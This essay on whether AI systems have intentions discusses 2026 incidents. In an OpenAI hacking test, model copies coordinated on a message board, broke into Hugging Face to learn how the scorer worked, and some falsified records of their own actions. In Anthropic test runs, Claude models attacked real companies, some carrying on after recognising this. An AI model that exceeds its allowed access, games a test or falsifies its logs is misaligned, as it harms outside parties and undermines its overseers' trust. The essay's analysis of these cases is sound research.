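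A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, separates these two causes. The researchers first gave language models small subtasks to find out what each model could do, then a larger task that needed the same abilities. A model that did worse on the larger task than its abilities allowed was not using them fully towards the goal. Most of the models fell short in this way, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

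Someone who thinks robots are only instruments could accept all these results. Searle could say that the system's goal is a useful fiction, and Baker could say that nothing in the system ever thinks "I shall". Ward and colleagues themselves distinguish intention as they define it from an intentional mental state. But if a robot passes the tests, critics can't explain its choices by its operator's purposes alone, because the tests pick out choices that depend on what the robot predicts will happen.

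### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI's technical report says the company had turned off certain safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI calls each running copy of a model an "agent", but "copy" is a better word here because it leaves open whether the model is an agent in the philosophical sense.

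Each copy had to use one specified flaw in a particular program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the copies to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that the copies later discussed with each other were among those 198.

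Three researchers, two of them from the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the copies did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how copies with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 copies used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nearly all the copies involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

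Without being asked, the copies reached private data and credentials at Hugging Face and later broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. About 7 per cent of the copies whose records METR examined had also falsified part of the record of their own actions, again without being asked, though METR found only small trials of this.

OpenAI's technical report calls these actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tasks. According to METR's more specific account, the copies went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified flaw, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in the answer they already had.

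Language models like these write out their reasoning before they act. METR used a model to sort the reasoning of 100 copies that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Copies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
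| Helping the other copies | 21 |

A copy could have several reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and copies of that model had joined in the attack. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, but it found that the model often adopted the point of view of the copy whose record it was reading.

Many copies recognised that Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part. In another exchange, a copy proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. A second copy vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. METR found a handful of cases in which a copy considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

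A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent, but he was speaking about OpenAI rather than the agent. OpenAI could have not wanted the break-in at all while its systems were aiming at it, just as someone can hire a locksmith to open one door and later learn that he also went through the house next door.

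### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Here too, Claude's task was to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests had left them connected to it.

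| Model | What it did that nobody had intended | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software publicly, and it ran on 15 real systems | Suspected that this was the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
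| An internal research model | Broke into a real company's application after failing to reach the fictional target | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that releasing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It decided that it was in a simulation partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of any model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. The facts mostly support this. A model that attacks a real company because its operator told it the company was imaginary is like the removal man whose client lied to him, except that Anthropic was mistaken rather than lying.

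The four runs of Opus 4.7 fit this account less well. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the runs mentions that reasoning in only two of the four. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and when it reached this conclusion it had published most of the evidence only in summary.

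### Habits or aims

On one reading, training and badly designed tests fully explain these events. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding system became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced them. It had also trained models to cooperate on some tasks, and believes this spread to tasks where cooperation was forbidden. It then gave the copies impossible problems and a lot of time. In a later experiment, running a model with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

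On another reading, the copies formed intermediate aims that their operators didn't share. Nobody told them to learn about the scorer, collect login details or divide up the work. Some copies agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Many carried on after writing that they were acting outside their instructions, so ignorance can't explain what they did.

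These readings conflict less than they seem to, because training can produce real aims, as Fagin's training did in the Artful Dodger. Anyone ruling out intermediate aims would also have to claim that training gave the copies only habits, so that they broke into things whether or not it would help.

Some of METR's evidence counts against habit as the explanation. One copy that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the program it had to attack. It sent other copies to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. A habit would probably have kept it going, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. METR also found that copies often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting, which points towards habit.

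Further experiments could distinguish among these possibilities and a third, that the copies wanted access to other people's systems for some purpose beyond the test.

| What researchers could change | If breaking in is a habit | If it is a means of passing the test | If it serves a goal beyond the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the copies that the answer they already have will pass | Break-ins continue | Break-ins mostly stop | Break-ins continue |
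| Give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible | Break-ins continue | Break-ins mostly stop | Break-ins continue |
| Show that access would be useless for any purpose | Break-ins continue | Break-ins mostly stop | Break-ins mostly stop |

The first change applies Ward and colleagues' test, since it secures the outcome that the copies seemed to want. For Anthropic's models, the obvious experiment is to repeat the tests with a safe imitation of the internet and tell the models that the systems they can reach are real. If Opus 4.7 still attacked, a false belief about simulations could not explain the attack.

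Outsiders have not been able to run such experiments on the model that mattered most. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and METR could not question it. METR's investigation also did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

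Until somebody does this work, the written reasoning and the behaviour give fairly good evidence that many copies at OpenAI were trying to learn about the scorer. The harm to Hugging Face looks like a side effect, since more harm would not have brought them closer to passing. There is much less evidence that they had a goal beyond the test. Some copies started collecting access and information for the group without asking whether it would help with their own tasks, but the group was mostly working on ways to pass.

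### When people blame machines

Most people decide whether a machine meant to do something without running experiments. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, depending on the version, knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants judged the three similarly on blame and on mental states such as wanting to cause harm. When given the option, they were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense.

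The participants also blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense the danger of excusing the humans responsible. If so, people's answers about blame partly reflect the consequences they expect from blaming a robot, which also concerned Bryson.

The study shows how people think about robots, but it is weak evidence that robots have intentions, because people see intentions in almost anything that moves in the right way. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all of them described it as a story about living beings, with chases and fights, though nobody thinks the triangles wanted anything.

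Moral disapproval affects these judgements too. Joshua Knobe (2003) told people about a company chairman who starts a programme to make money and says that he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same. People may likewise be quicker to say that a robot acted intentionally when it steals silver than when it trims the wrong hedge.

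How OpenAI's copies changed course when a lead failed is better evidence of what they were trying to do than how excited they sounded. Language models write like people, which makes it more tempting to imagine a person behind the words. When one copy found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", and it is hard to read that without imagining someone excited. But a model that has learned from human writing could produce those words whatever was going on inside it.
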